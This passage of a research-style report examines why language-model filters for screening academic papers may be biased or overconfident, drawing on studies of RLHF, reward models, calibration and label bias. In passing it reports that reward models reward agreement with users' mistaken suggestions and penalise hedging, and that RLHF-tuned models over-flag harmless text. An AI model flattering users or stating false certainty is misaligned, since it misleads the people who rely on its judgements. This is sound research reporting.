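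The preference for stronger universities was much more visible in the probabilities behind the ratings. Ministral 8B gave both papers the same rating in 94.2% of the pairs of accepted papers. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, the stronger university scored higher in 68.6% of pairs and the weaker in 26.6%. They suggest that later training may mask an underlying preference, but rounding to whole numbers would also hide small differences. Either way, a filter that ranks papers by a finely graded score could show a preference that would rarely change a yes-or-no answer.

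Both experiments asked models to judge quality, and a model that treats a famous university as a sign of good work may not treat it as a sign of relevance. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) tested relevance, which is closer to screening. The study gave four models the title and abstract of a paper along with 20, 30 or 48 of its references, each with an abstract, and asked for the most relevant, usually ten. The references were real, but the study replaced their authors' names with invented ones that were either all male or all female.

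GPT-4o leaned towards male names. He measured this with an index that divides the difference between the male and female selection rates by their sum. Across all fields, the index ranged from 0.009 to 0.042, which means that GPT-4o chose papers with male names about 2% to 9% more often. At the top of that range, a paper chosen 32% of the time with female names would be chosen 35% of the time with male names. The two Claude models instead tended to favour whichever gender was more common in the list. No model showed a significant bias when the list was evenly split, which is hard to explain if GPT-4o simply preferred male names.

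The models in He's study had to choose a fixed number of papers, so a small preference could decide which of two similar papers got the last place. In a filter that judges each paper separately, papers don't compete for places. The filter may not see names either; LLMSurver's prompt, for example, supplies only the title and abstract. Like the Konstanz comparison, these experiments can't show which stage of training produced a model's preference.

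### A model and two researchers choose from the same papers

In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues compared a model's choices with people's on a real project. They collected 280 papers on how food systems change. Two researchers and Anthropic's Claude each rated every paper from one to three stars. The researchers then agreed on the 31 papers they considered most relevant and compared them with the 31 that Claude rated highest. Only six of the 31 papers (about 20%) were on both lists. Two random selections of 31 would share 3.4 papers on average (31 × 31 / 280).

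Lahlou and colleagues attribute the low overlap to "mainstreaming", a pull towards the established views that dominate the training text, though they describe the overlap as only an indirect indication of it. Two literature reviews written by Claude give this interpretation some support. The review based on Claude's own selection followed the field's dominant theory, while the one based on the researchers' selection was more critical and paid more attention to power and colonial history. A more direct test would be to compare how often other work cites the papers on each list.

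The two lists could also differ because the researchers valued originality, knew what their project needed and had read or skimmed many of the papers. The researchers didn't agree closely with each other either. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best reported agreement between a researcher and a model was 0.17. The researchers settled their list of 31 through discussion, so the six papers can't be compared with the overlap between two people's separate choices.

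The 20% also does not measure false exclusions, because the team had already accepted all 280 papers as relevant and was asking which were the most important. A filter could have ranked them very differently from the researchers and still kept all 280. The result matters more for tools that pass on only the top few papers, such as a weekly digest.

### Published reviews in the training data

Pretraining can also distort tests of a filter. Systematic reviews list the studies they included. If a review's list is in the training text, the model may have learned which papers the reviewers chose, so a test on that review may partly measure the model's memory of the list. Researchers call this data leakage or contamination.

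Suppose a filter would find 80% of the relevant papers in a new review. In a test on an old review, it keeps all of the 30% of included studies that it has memorized, and finds 80% of the rest. Its measured recall is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%, which is six points higher than its recall would be on a new review.

Many tests run this risk. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025) used ten reviews from a dataset released in 2019, so a recent model could easily have been trained on them. This doesn't prove that leakage raised the scores. The study aimed mainly to compare ways of prompting the same model, and leakage would distort that comparison less than it would distort the recall figures.

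The safest protection is to run the filter on a review that is still in progress, because no published list exists that could have leaked into the model's training text. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing filters, favours such prospective studies and found nine among the studies it examined. Another option is to use reviews published after the model's training text ended. Adam and colleagues used four reviews published after 1 July 2024, and the training text of their three models ended in March 2023, December 2023 and June 2024.

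A publication date is not a complete safeguard, because a review may circulate as a preprint first, as the *PNAS* papers had. Developers of commercial models also rarely disclose their training data. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) gave the models none of the human decisions, but could not establish whether the papers were already in their training data. A test that is safe for one model may also be unsafe for its successor, whose training data ends later.

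Even when the review is new, the studies it includes are often years old, and the model's training text may cover them well. Testing on these studies is fair if the filter will be used on older literature, where it will have the same advantage. If the filter will sort each week's new preprints, the test papers should be newer than the training text.

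## What preference training does to decisions and to confidence

Preference training can make a filter more likely to answer INCLUDE or more likely to answer DISCARD. It can also raise the filter's confidence in its answers without making them more accurate, which matters if a review team uses that confidence to choose which decisions to check.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

In RLHF, the reward model learns to predict people's choices. It takes a request and a reply and returns one number, the reward.

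To train it, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 as

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two replies with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reply whose reward is one unit higher than the other's has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is two units higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Only differences between rewards are meaningful, so a reward of 5 is neither good nor bad by itself.

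The developers then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards replies that score well but that nobody wants, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of people's preferences. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

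Here x is the request, y is a reply, and π(y|x) is the probability that the tuned model gives that reply. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far these probabilities are from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's replies, and it is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

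This problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof rewrites the objective as β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and this solution. Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the objective is highest when that divergence is zero.

Tuning with RLHF multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Other forms of preference training adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). One of them, direct preference optimisation, aims at the same solution as RLHF.

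### How a reward changes a screening decision

Suppose a filter can reply only INCLUDE or DISCARD. Dividing the solution for one answer by the solution for the other removes Z(x) and leaves a rule about odds:

odds of INCLUDE after tuning = odds before × exp((r_INCLUDE − r_DISCARD)/β).

Suppose the reference model gives INCLUDE a probability of 0.30 for some paper, INCLUDE earns one unit more reward than DISCARD, and β is 0.5. The odds of INCLUDE start at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Tuning multiplies them by e², about 7.4, which raises them to about 3.17, a probability of about 0.76. A filter that takes the more likely answer would discard this paper before tuning and keep it afterward.

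The penalty stops the probability from rising above 0.76. Moving from 0.30 to 0.76 adds 0.46 to the expected reward and incurs a penalty of 0.22, a net gain of 0.24. Moving to 1 would add 0.70 but incur a penalty of 0.60, a net gain of 0.10. The probability would rise only to 0.54 with β at 1, but would exceed 0.999 with β at 0.1.

If the difference in reward is the same for every paper, tuning shifts all the probabilities but leaves the papers in the same order. With β at 0.5, a paper that began at 1% rises to 7% and one that began at 10% rises to 45%. The filter then keeps every paper that began above 12%. Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.88 would restore the original decisions. But if the difference in reward varies with the subject or wording of an abstract, the order changes too, and no single cut-off restores it.

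The one unit of reward in this example is invented, since reward models learn mostly from general chat. A filter's reply often includes a reason with the decision, and the reward applies to the whole reply, so a decision could become more likely simply because its reason is well written. Real training also only approximates the exact solution. The formula shows that a small reward could change many decisions, but the size and direction of the effect on screening have to be measured.

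### Over-predicting and under-predicting a label

The nearest measurement comes from abusive language. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025), in *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection*, asked four models to label social media posts and online comments. Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 had been through RLHF, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML had been through instruction tuning only. For each label c, the researchers calculated the prediction bias:

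bias_c = ((TP + FP) − (TP + FN)) / (TP + FN).

TP is the number of items that correctly received the label, FP the number that wrongly received it, and FN the number that should have received it but didn't. The formula compares how often the model used the label with how often it should have. A bias of +50% means the model used the label 1.5 times as often as it should have.

The formula doesn't measure whether the model labelled the right items. On the Konstanz papers, Qwen3 8B made many wrong choices but had a bias of only about +1%, while Llama-3 8B had a bias of +877%.

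The table gives the bias for the abusive label on the four datasets whose only labels are abusive and not abusive. The last column leaves out Civil-Comments.

| Model | Civil-Comments | HASOC 2019 | HatEval | OLID | Average | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B (RLHF) | +508% | +2% | +15% | +29% | +139% | +16% |
| GPT-3.5 (RLHF) | +86% | +7% | −16% | +5% | +21% | −1% |
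| Flan-T5 XL (instruction tuning) | −32% | −24% | 0% | −38% | −24% | −21% |
| OPT-IML 1.3B (instruction tuning) | +112% | −60% | −52% | −47% | −12% | −53% |

On average, the RLHF models over-predicted abuse and the instruction-tuned models under-predicted it. But one dataset, Civil-Comments, dominates these averages. Only 8% of its comments were toxic, and Llama 2-Chat labeled about half of all its comments toxic. Without that dataset, Llama 2-Chat still over-predicted moderately, GPT-3.5 was close to neutral, and OPT-IML under-predicted far more than it did with the dataset included.

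This measure is very sensitive to false positives when the label is rare. A model that finds every abusive item but also flags 10% of the harmless ones would have a bias of +14% if 42% of the items were abusive, as in HatEval, but +115% if 8% were. In a collection of papers where 1% are relevant, the same 10% error rate would give a bias of +990%. A very large bias in screening may therefore come from a modest rate of false positives.

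Zhang and colleagues conjecture that RLHF, particularly its safety training, taught the models to flag anything suspicious. They suggest that the instruction-tuned models under-predicted abuse because their training included abuse datasets in which most items were harmless. The experiment did not test either explanation, because the four models also differ in size and developer, and no model was tested both before and after RLHF.

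All four models are old, and the direction of the effect may not carry over to screening. For a moderator, flagging a doubtful post is the cautious choice. In screening, the cautious choice depends on the instructions: INCLUDE is cautious if they say to keep doubtful papers, but DISCARD may look cautious if they stress strict criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the bias through the prompt. When they told Llama 2-Chat which label was more common, its average bias went from +139% to −9%, but its bias was +94% on Civil-Comments and −67% on HASOC. They instead told GPT-3.5 about its earlier mistakes, such as using a label too often, and its bias came to within 10% of zero on every dataset. However, its F1 score fell on Civil-Comments and HatEval, so on those datasets it used the label about as often as it should but chose the items less well.

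### What reward models score highly

If a model's rewards come from chat, the features of a good chat answer may affect how it screens papers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured the effect of such features one at a time. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured (with lists, for example), vaguer or more jargon-heavy. GPT-4o then rewrote each result back to a plain version, so both answers in each pair had been rewritten. Four reward models scored the pairs, three commercial chat models judged them, and people voted on a sample.

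The models favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. The reward models' preference for structure mostly matched people's, differing in about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority of human voters more than half the time.

The training data contained a weaker form of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one answer was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn slight tendencies like these into general rules. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the same process for length, noting that longer replies appear too often among the preferred ones and that earlier work found RLHF greatly amplifies the imbalance.

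Developers have tried to remove the preference for length and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. The oldest favoured long correct answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, penalised long answers so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

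The same researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five reward models scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer more often than not. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. (They also often rewarded agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion.)

Both groups reduced these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature always lost, which cut disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging and subtracted it. This reduced the penalty on hedging and left average accuracy on a general test at 70.1%.

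All these preferences concern the replies a model writes, so they don't show that a filter prefers papers with structured or jargon-filled abstracts. There is some evidence, though, that the length of a text affects how models grade it. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and lengthen web passages while preserving their meaning. Four other models gave the shortened passages lower relevance grades, and lengthening tended to raise initially low grades. Changing sentences between active and passive voice made no systematic difference. The experiment does not connect this to preference training, and a shortened passage may also lose useful detail. Still, a filter might underrate a relevant paper with a very short abstract.

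If training penalizes hedging and rewards direct answers, a model that filters papers will learn to give its reasons without expressing doubt, even when a paper is borderline. A reviewer then can't tell from the tone of the reasons whether a decision needs checking.

### Calibration and how preference training damages it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the decisions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts decisions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

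ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|.

Here n_m is the number of decisions in bin m and N is the total. If a model makes half its decisions at 99% confidence and gets 95% of them right, and makes the other half at 80% confidence and gets 70% right, its ECE is (4 + 10)/2, or 7 percentage points.

The worked example above shows a calibration failure. If the reference model was calibrated, 30% of papers like the one in the example are relevant. Tuning raises the model's probability of relevance to 76% but doesn't change how many of those papers are relevant.

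Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish several meanings of a language model's confidence: the probability it assigns to the text of its answer, the confidence it states when asked, and signs such as hedging. A model may be well calibrated by one of these and poorly calibrated by another. The tool described in *TiAb Review Plugin* uses stated confidence.

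OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that RLHF made it less so. Developers have published little about calibration since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. A review team choosing between these models therefore can't use those reports to compare their calibration.

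Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute poor calibration after tuning to "preference collapse", in which a tuned model favours the preferred reply more strongly than people did. The formulas above show how this can happen. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and the reference model gives both the same probability. Under Bradley–Terry, A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), so tuning makes the odds of A over B equal to (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). With β at 1, the model chooses A 70% of the time, matching people. With β at 0.5 it chooses A 84% of the time, and with β at 0.1 more than 99.9%.

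Xiao and colleagues argue that the same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct. They trained several finished models further on questions with known answers, which cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5% without harming performance. Their analysis also implies that, past a certain level of accuracy, further gains in accuracy worsen calibration.

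### Training on answers that a program can check

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or programming problems, and usually receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This training doesn't use human preferences, but it can also cause overconfidence. The reward doesn't depend on how uncertain the model is, so a model that puts all its probability on one correct answer gets the highest possible score.

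*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B this way and tracked its confidence on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Calibration improved on one measure and worsened on another. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.311 to 0.248 because more of the model's confident answers were right. ECE computed only over the bins where the model was overconfident worsened from 0.312 to 0.362.

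AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, also got worse. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 when confidence was measured by the probability of the answer, and from 0.609 to 0.532, barely better than chance, when the model stated its confidence in words. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that this kind of training makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its modified training objective prevented this decline in two small mathematics models.

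To fix the problem, Ma and colleagues had the model write its answer first and then a confidence score, and rewarded the two separately. Accuracy averaged 60.8%, slightly higher than with ordinary training, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence was 0.128, compared with 0.372 after ordinary training.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to screening, in which Qwen3 models of three sizes labelled text as safe or unsafe. Before further training, their ECE was 16 to 24 percentage points. Reinforcement learning on 500 labelled examples reduced it to 11 to 12 points, mainly by making more answers correct. Ordinary supervised training on the same examples reduced it to 4 to 5 points, with slightly lower accuracy. A modified form of reinforcement learning, which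 pushed the model's confidence towards 50% whenever its decision was wrong, kept the accuracy and reduced ECE to 7 to 9 points.

The researchers also found why the models were so confident. When a model reasoned before answering, its final word mostly repeated a conclusion it had already reached in its reasoning. They sampled 64 replies to each question, and in at least 94% of them the model gave its decision a probability above 0.99. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to the opposite answer on another item. At least 92% of the decisions flipped, and the model was nearly certain of the new decisions too.

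A filter that reasons before deciding would have the same weakness. Once it has written that the display-wall paper lacks an immersive environment, it will almost certainly output DISCARD. The probability of that word reflects how well the decision fits the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

### Confidence in wrong judgements of relevance

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* measured language models' confidence in their judgements of relevance. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters judged how relevant web passages were to search queries, using two sets released in 2019 and 2020 that people had already graded. When they had to choose between relevant and not relevant, the models overrated 19% to 45% of the passages and underrated 2% to 11%.

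The table gives each model's average confidence in its decisions on the 2019 queries. The models graded passages from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted grades of 2 and 3 as relevant.

| Model | Correctly judged relevant | Wrongly judged relevant | Correctly judged irrelevant | Wrongly judged irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.977 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.902 | 0.881 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
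| Mistral 7B | 0.939 | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.904 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.991 | 0.986 |

The models were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In another test, they judged which of two passages was more relevant, then judged again with the order reversed. The two choices contradicted each other for between 24% and 45% of the pairs. In about three-quarters of those cases, the model's confidence was above 0.95 both times.

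The researchers conclude that confidence is not a useful sign of a reliable judgement, but the averages don't fully establish this for false exclusions. On both sets of queries, every model was slightly less confident on average when it wrongly rejected a passage than when it rightly rejected one, by between 0.005 and 0.049. A gap that small could still be useful if the wrong rejections cluster at low confidence, which can't be determined from the averages.

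The models are small, and the study used one basic prompt and short passages. A model that overrates web passages won't necessarily keep too many papers. Qwen3 8B overrated more than a fifth of the passages, yet it missed over a third of the relevant Konstanz papers.

### Sending only doubtful papers to people

One way to divide the work is to let the model decide when it is confident and send the other papers to people. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) describes a basic obstacle to this. Screening software treats an INCLUDE with a hedged reason the same as one the model is certain about, so reviewers can't easily tell which decisions to check.

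A confidence score with a fixed cut-off doesn't solve the problem if the model is overconfident. Suppose people check only the rejections with a confidence below 0.90. They would miss a wrong rejection of average confidence from any of the four models in the table above.

When relevant papers are rare, a filter with a high confidence cut-off can still discard a large share of them, even if it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a collection of 10,000 papers contains 100 relevant ones, and a perfectly calibrated filter discards 9,000 papers with an average confidence of 99.7% that they are irrelevant. It still discards 27 of the 100 relevant papers.

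The cut-off should depend on the cost of each kind of error. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard rule, which is to keep a paper if its probability of relevance is at least

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

where c_FP is the cost of a false inclusion and c_FN the cost of a false exclusion. If missing a relevant paper is 99 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, the filter should keep everything with a probability of 1% or more.

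This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose preference training has favoured DISCARD by one unit of reward, with β at 0.5. A paper with a true 6.9% chance of being relevant then appears to have a 1% chance, so the filter discards papers that are almost seven times as likely to be relevant as the team intended.

Gans argues that developers should generally train models to give accurate probabilities and let users decide afterwards how much each kind of error matters. Building those priorities into training can make the model treat two different cases alike, and no later cut-off can separate them. The argument depends on a condition that does not always hold, and on users applying the cut-off correctly. If users find probabilities too laborious to use, building the priorities into training may work better.

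A team can avoid part of the calibration problem by ranking the rejected papers by confidence and checking the lowest-ranked ones, however high their scores are. Inflating all the scores in the same way doesn't change the order. How much this checking helps then depends on how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, which AUROC measures.

Suppose a filter has discarded 9,000 papers, 20 of them relevant, and people have time to check 900. Checking at random would recover two of the 20 on average. Checking the least confident decisions first could recover more. The AUROC values that Ma and colleagues measured on AIME 2024 allow a rough estimate, if the scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width. After ordinary reinforcement learning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.556, so ranking by it would recover about three of the 20. The probability of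 the answer had an AUROC of 0.736, so ranking by that would recover about seven. After the repair, stated confidence reached 0.914, enough to recover about 15. These AUROC values come from mathematics problems, so a team would need to measure AUROC on its own labelled papers before relying on a ranking.

Ranking works best on papers the model is unsure about. If a model misunderstands a criterion and applies its mistake with near-certainty, as models tend to do after reasoning their way to a wrong conclusion, the relevant papers it wrongly rejects will be at the end of the list, which nobody reaches.

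## Telling the sources of a skew apart

When a filter keeps wrongly rejecting the same kind of paper, the cause could be its pretraining, instruction tuning, preference training or prompt. Comparing finished models, as the Konstanz group did, can't separate these causes. Testing more models doesn't help much, because each one differs from the others in several ways at once.

The prompt is the easiest cause to test because anyone can change it while keeping the same model. To test a stage of training, researchers need either checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) or the means to repeat the stage themselves. A few such experiments exist, but none uses paper screening as its task.

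### Ability and leaning

A model may miss relevant papers because it can't tell them from irrelevant ones, or because it can tell them apart but leans towards DISCARD. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language models. It uses two quantities, the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F), c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

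For a filter, H is recall and F is the share of irrelevant papers it keeps. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the filter separates relevant from irrelevant papers better. The filter leans towards DISCARD when c is positive and towards INCLUDE when c is negative.

On the Konstanz papers, Llama-3 8B had a sensitivity (d′) of 3.3, a criterion (c) of −0.34 and a recall of 98%. Qwen3 8B had a d′ of 3.0, a c of +1.15 and a recall of 64%. With Qwen's criterion and its own sensitivity, Llama-3 8B would have had a recall of about 69%, so most of the gap comes from the models' different leanings. This estimate assumes that the model's evidence for relevant and irrelevant papers follows bell curves of equal width. Qwen's leaning did not show up in its prediction bias, which was about +1%.

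Prompts seem to act mainly on the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports this for models that refuse unsafe requests. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether people or AI systems had written each text, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) by 1.19 on average and discriminability (d′) by only 0.14.

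### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*) designed an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement familiar from human psychology. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate to some purpose, then asked again after mentioning a figure of 74%. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

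The researchers chose two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, because their developers had published the training data. OLMo's original instruction data was Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers. The researchers trained each model on each dataset separately, a method they call cross-tuning. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which produced twelve tuned models.

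If biases came from the instruction data, the models trained on Tulu-2 should resemble each other whatever their pretraining. If biases came from pretraining, the models built on OLMo should resemble each other whatever their instruction data. To measure resemblance, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and calculated the distances between points.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
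|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the groups separate. Grouping by pretrained model separated the models clearly better than grouping by instruction data. Models with different pretraining were 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, compared with only 4% for instruction data. But the silhouette score for grouping by pretrained model was only 0.104, so even those groups overlapped heavily. The random seed also mattered, and for some biases the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another.

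Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that others had trained on two instruction datasets.

The pretrained models did not necessarily show these biases before tuning. In belief bias, one of the 32, the believability of a conclusion affects whether the model accepts the argument for it. On valid arguments, OLMo went from 0.04 before tuning to −0.32 after tuning on its original instruction data, while T5 went from −0.03 to +0.50 on its own. Most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction associated with their pretrained model, so tuning evidently brought the bias out, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction. A researcher who had compared each model only before and after its usual tuning would have blamed the instruction data.

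The experiment has several limits. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting models only partly reproduced the biases of the original tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The two pretrained models also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of pretraining itself. Both models are small and old by current standards. The experiment varied instruction tuning, so it can't show what RLHF does, and none of the 32 tests involved screening papers.

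### When a bias appears during training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints for social stereotypes. Each test compared two sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and recorded which the model found more probable. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly stable through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The preference was stronger for words that occurred together more often in the pretraining text, as the earlier account of word frequency would predict.

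*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) varied only the preference training. It applied three forms of this training to Llama 3 8B and measured which personality traits the model associated with speakers of African American English and of Standard American English. None of the three changed these associations much. The traits associated with explicitly named racial groups were easier to change. Preference training may therefore affect a model's response to a named group more than its response to a style of writing.

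Both experiments measured associations using word probabilities. Later training has more visible effects when researchers ask a model to make a choice or classify a text. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct treated the coin as fair, but a strong bias towards the harmless result appeared after direct preference optimisation.

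OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same kinds of training but never developed this bias. Its preference data compared strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's data compared chat replies. The effect of preference training therefore seems to depend on what the preferences are about.

Laubrock's task was closer to screening, because the model reads a whole text and assigns it to one of two classes. With the prompt unchanged, sensitivity (d′) fell between the end of pretraining and the end of all later training in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. OLMo 2's d′ on summaries of textbook chapters was −0.12 after pretraining, −0.50 after instruction tuning, −0.46 after preference training and −0.44 at the end. A negative value means that the model judged human texts more AI-like than AI texts. Most of the changes in other models also came with instruction tuning, although OLMo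 3 Instruct's sensitivity on short chat messages fell only with preference training.

Later training sometimes improved judgements. Several pretrained models were poor at telling whether statements containing "not" were true until further training fixed this. In a separate experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. OLMo 2 became better at identifying AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it then ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. Evidently, a small part of the instruction data can determine the direction of a judgement.

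Pretraining could therefore leave a filter with a weak association for an unusual term, and later training could determine whether the filter excludes a paper as a result.

### A lean towards "No"

Some filters ask a yes-or-no question about each criterion, so a model that prefers one of those words will make systematic errors. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. Five models answered questions about legal texts, first with two neutral options (such as "valid" or "void") and then in yes-or-no form. In English, the yes-or-no form increased the number of answers on the negative side by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o's count rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394.

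The skew was more a preference for the word "No" than a tendency to disagree. When Braun asked whether the models disagreed with a statement, so that "No" meant agreement, four of the five still answered "No" more often than their answers to the neutral question would predict. There was no clear pattern in German and Polish.

All five were finished models, so the experiment can't show which training stage caused the preference. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. On yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, the models moderately favoured "No". The tuned versions and the larger models generally used the labels more evenly. On a set of reading comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time, and its tuned version about 63%. The tuned Llama models had also been through preference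 training, so this comparison measures the combined effect of the later stages.

Bhatt and Ivanova also estimated how much each model favoured each label and subtracted it. When they applied an estimate from one model to a related model, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. The rate was the same when they changed only the prompt, and about 22% when they changed only the dataset. The preference for certain labels is therefore specific to the combination of model, prompt and dataset.

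Other tests confirm that the direction of the skew varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) found that most of the 29 models tested favoured "Yes" or "No" regardless of the logic of the question, but the favoured word depended on the model. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool made sense in a given situation, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the 21 models whose leaning they could measure well, 18 approved less often than they should have. Two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters leaned in opposite directions.

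They then reversed the question, so that "No" meant approval. Four of the 16 models were biased mainly toward the word "No", while the other twelve were biased against approval under either wording. The same check would work on a filter. A bias toward "No" excludes papers when the question is about an inclusion criterion, but keeps them when it is about an exclusion criterion. A bias against accepting papers would exclude them in both cases.

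### Opposite errors from tuned models

If RLHF pushed every model towards the same label, models with more preference training should make the same kind of error. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) audited three open 7-billion-parameter models on social media posts. The table shows the shares of harmful posts they missed and harmless posts they wrongly flagged.

| Model | Hate speech missed | Wrongly flagged as hate speech | Offensive posts missed | Wrongly flagged as offensive |
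|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
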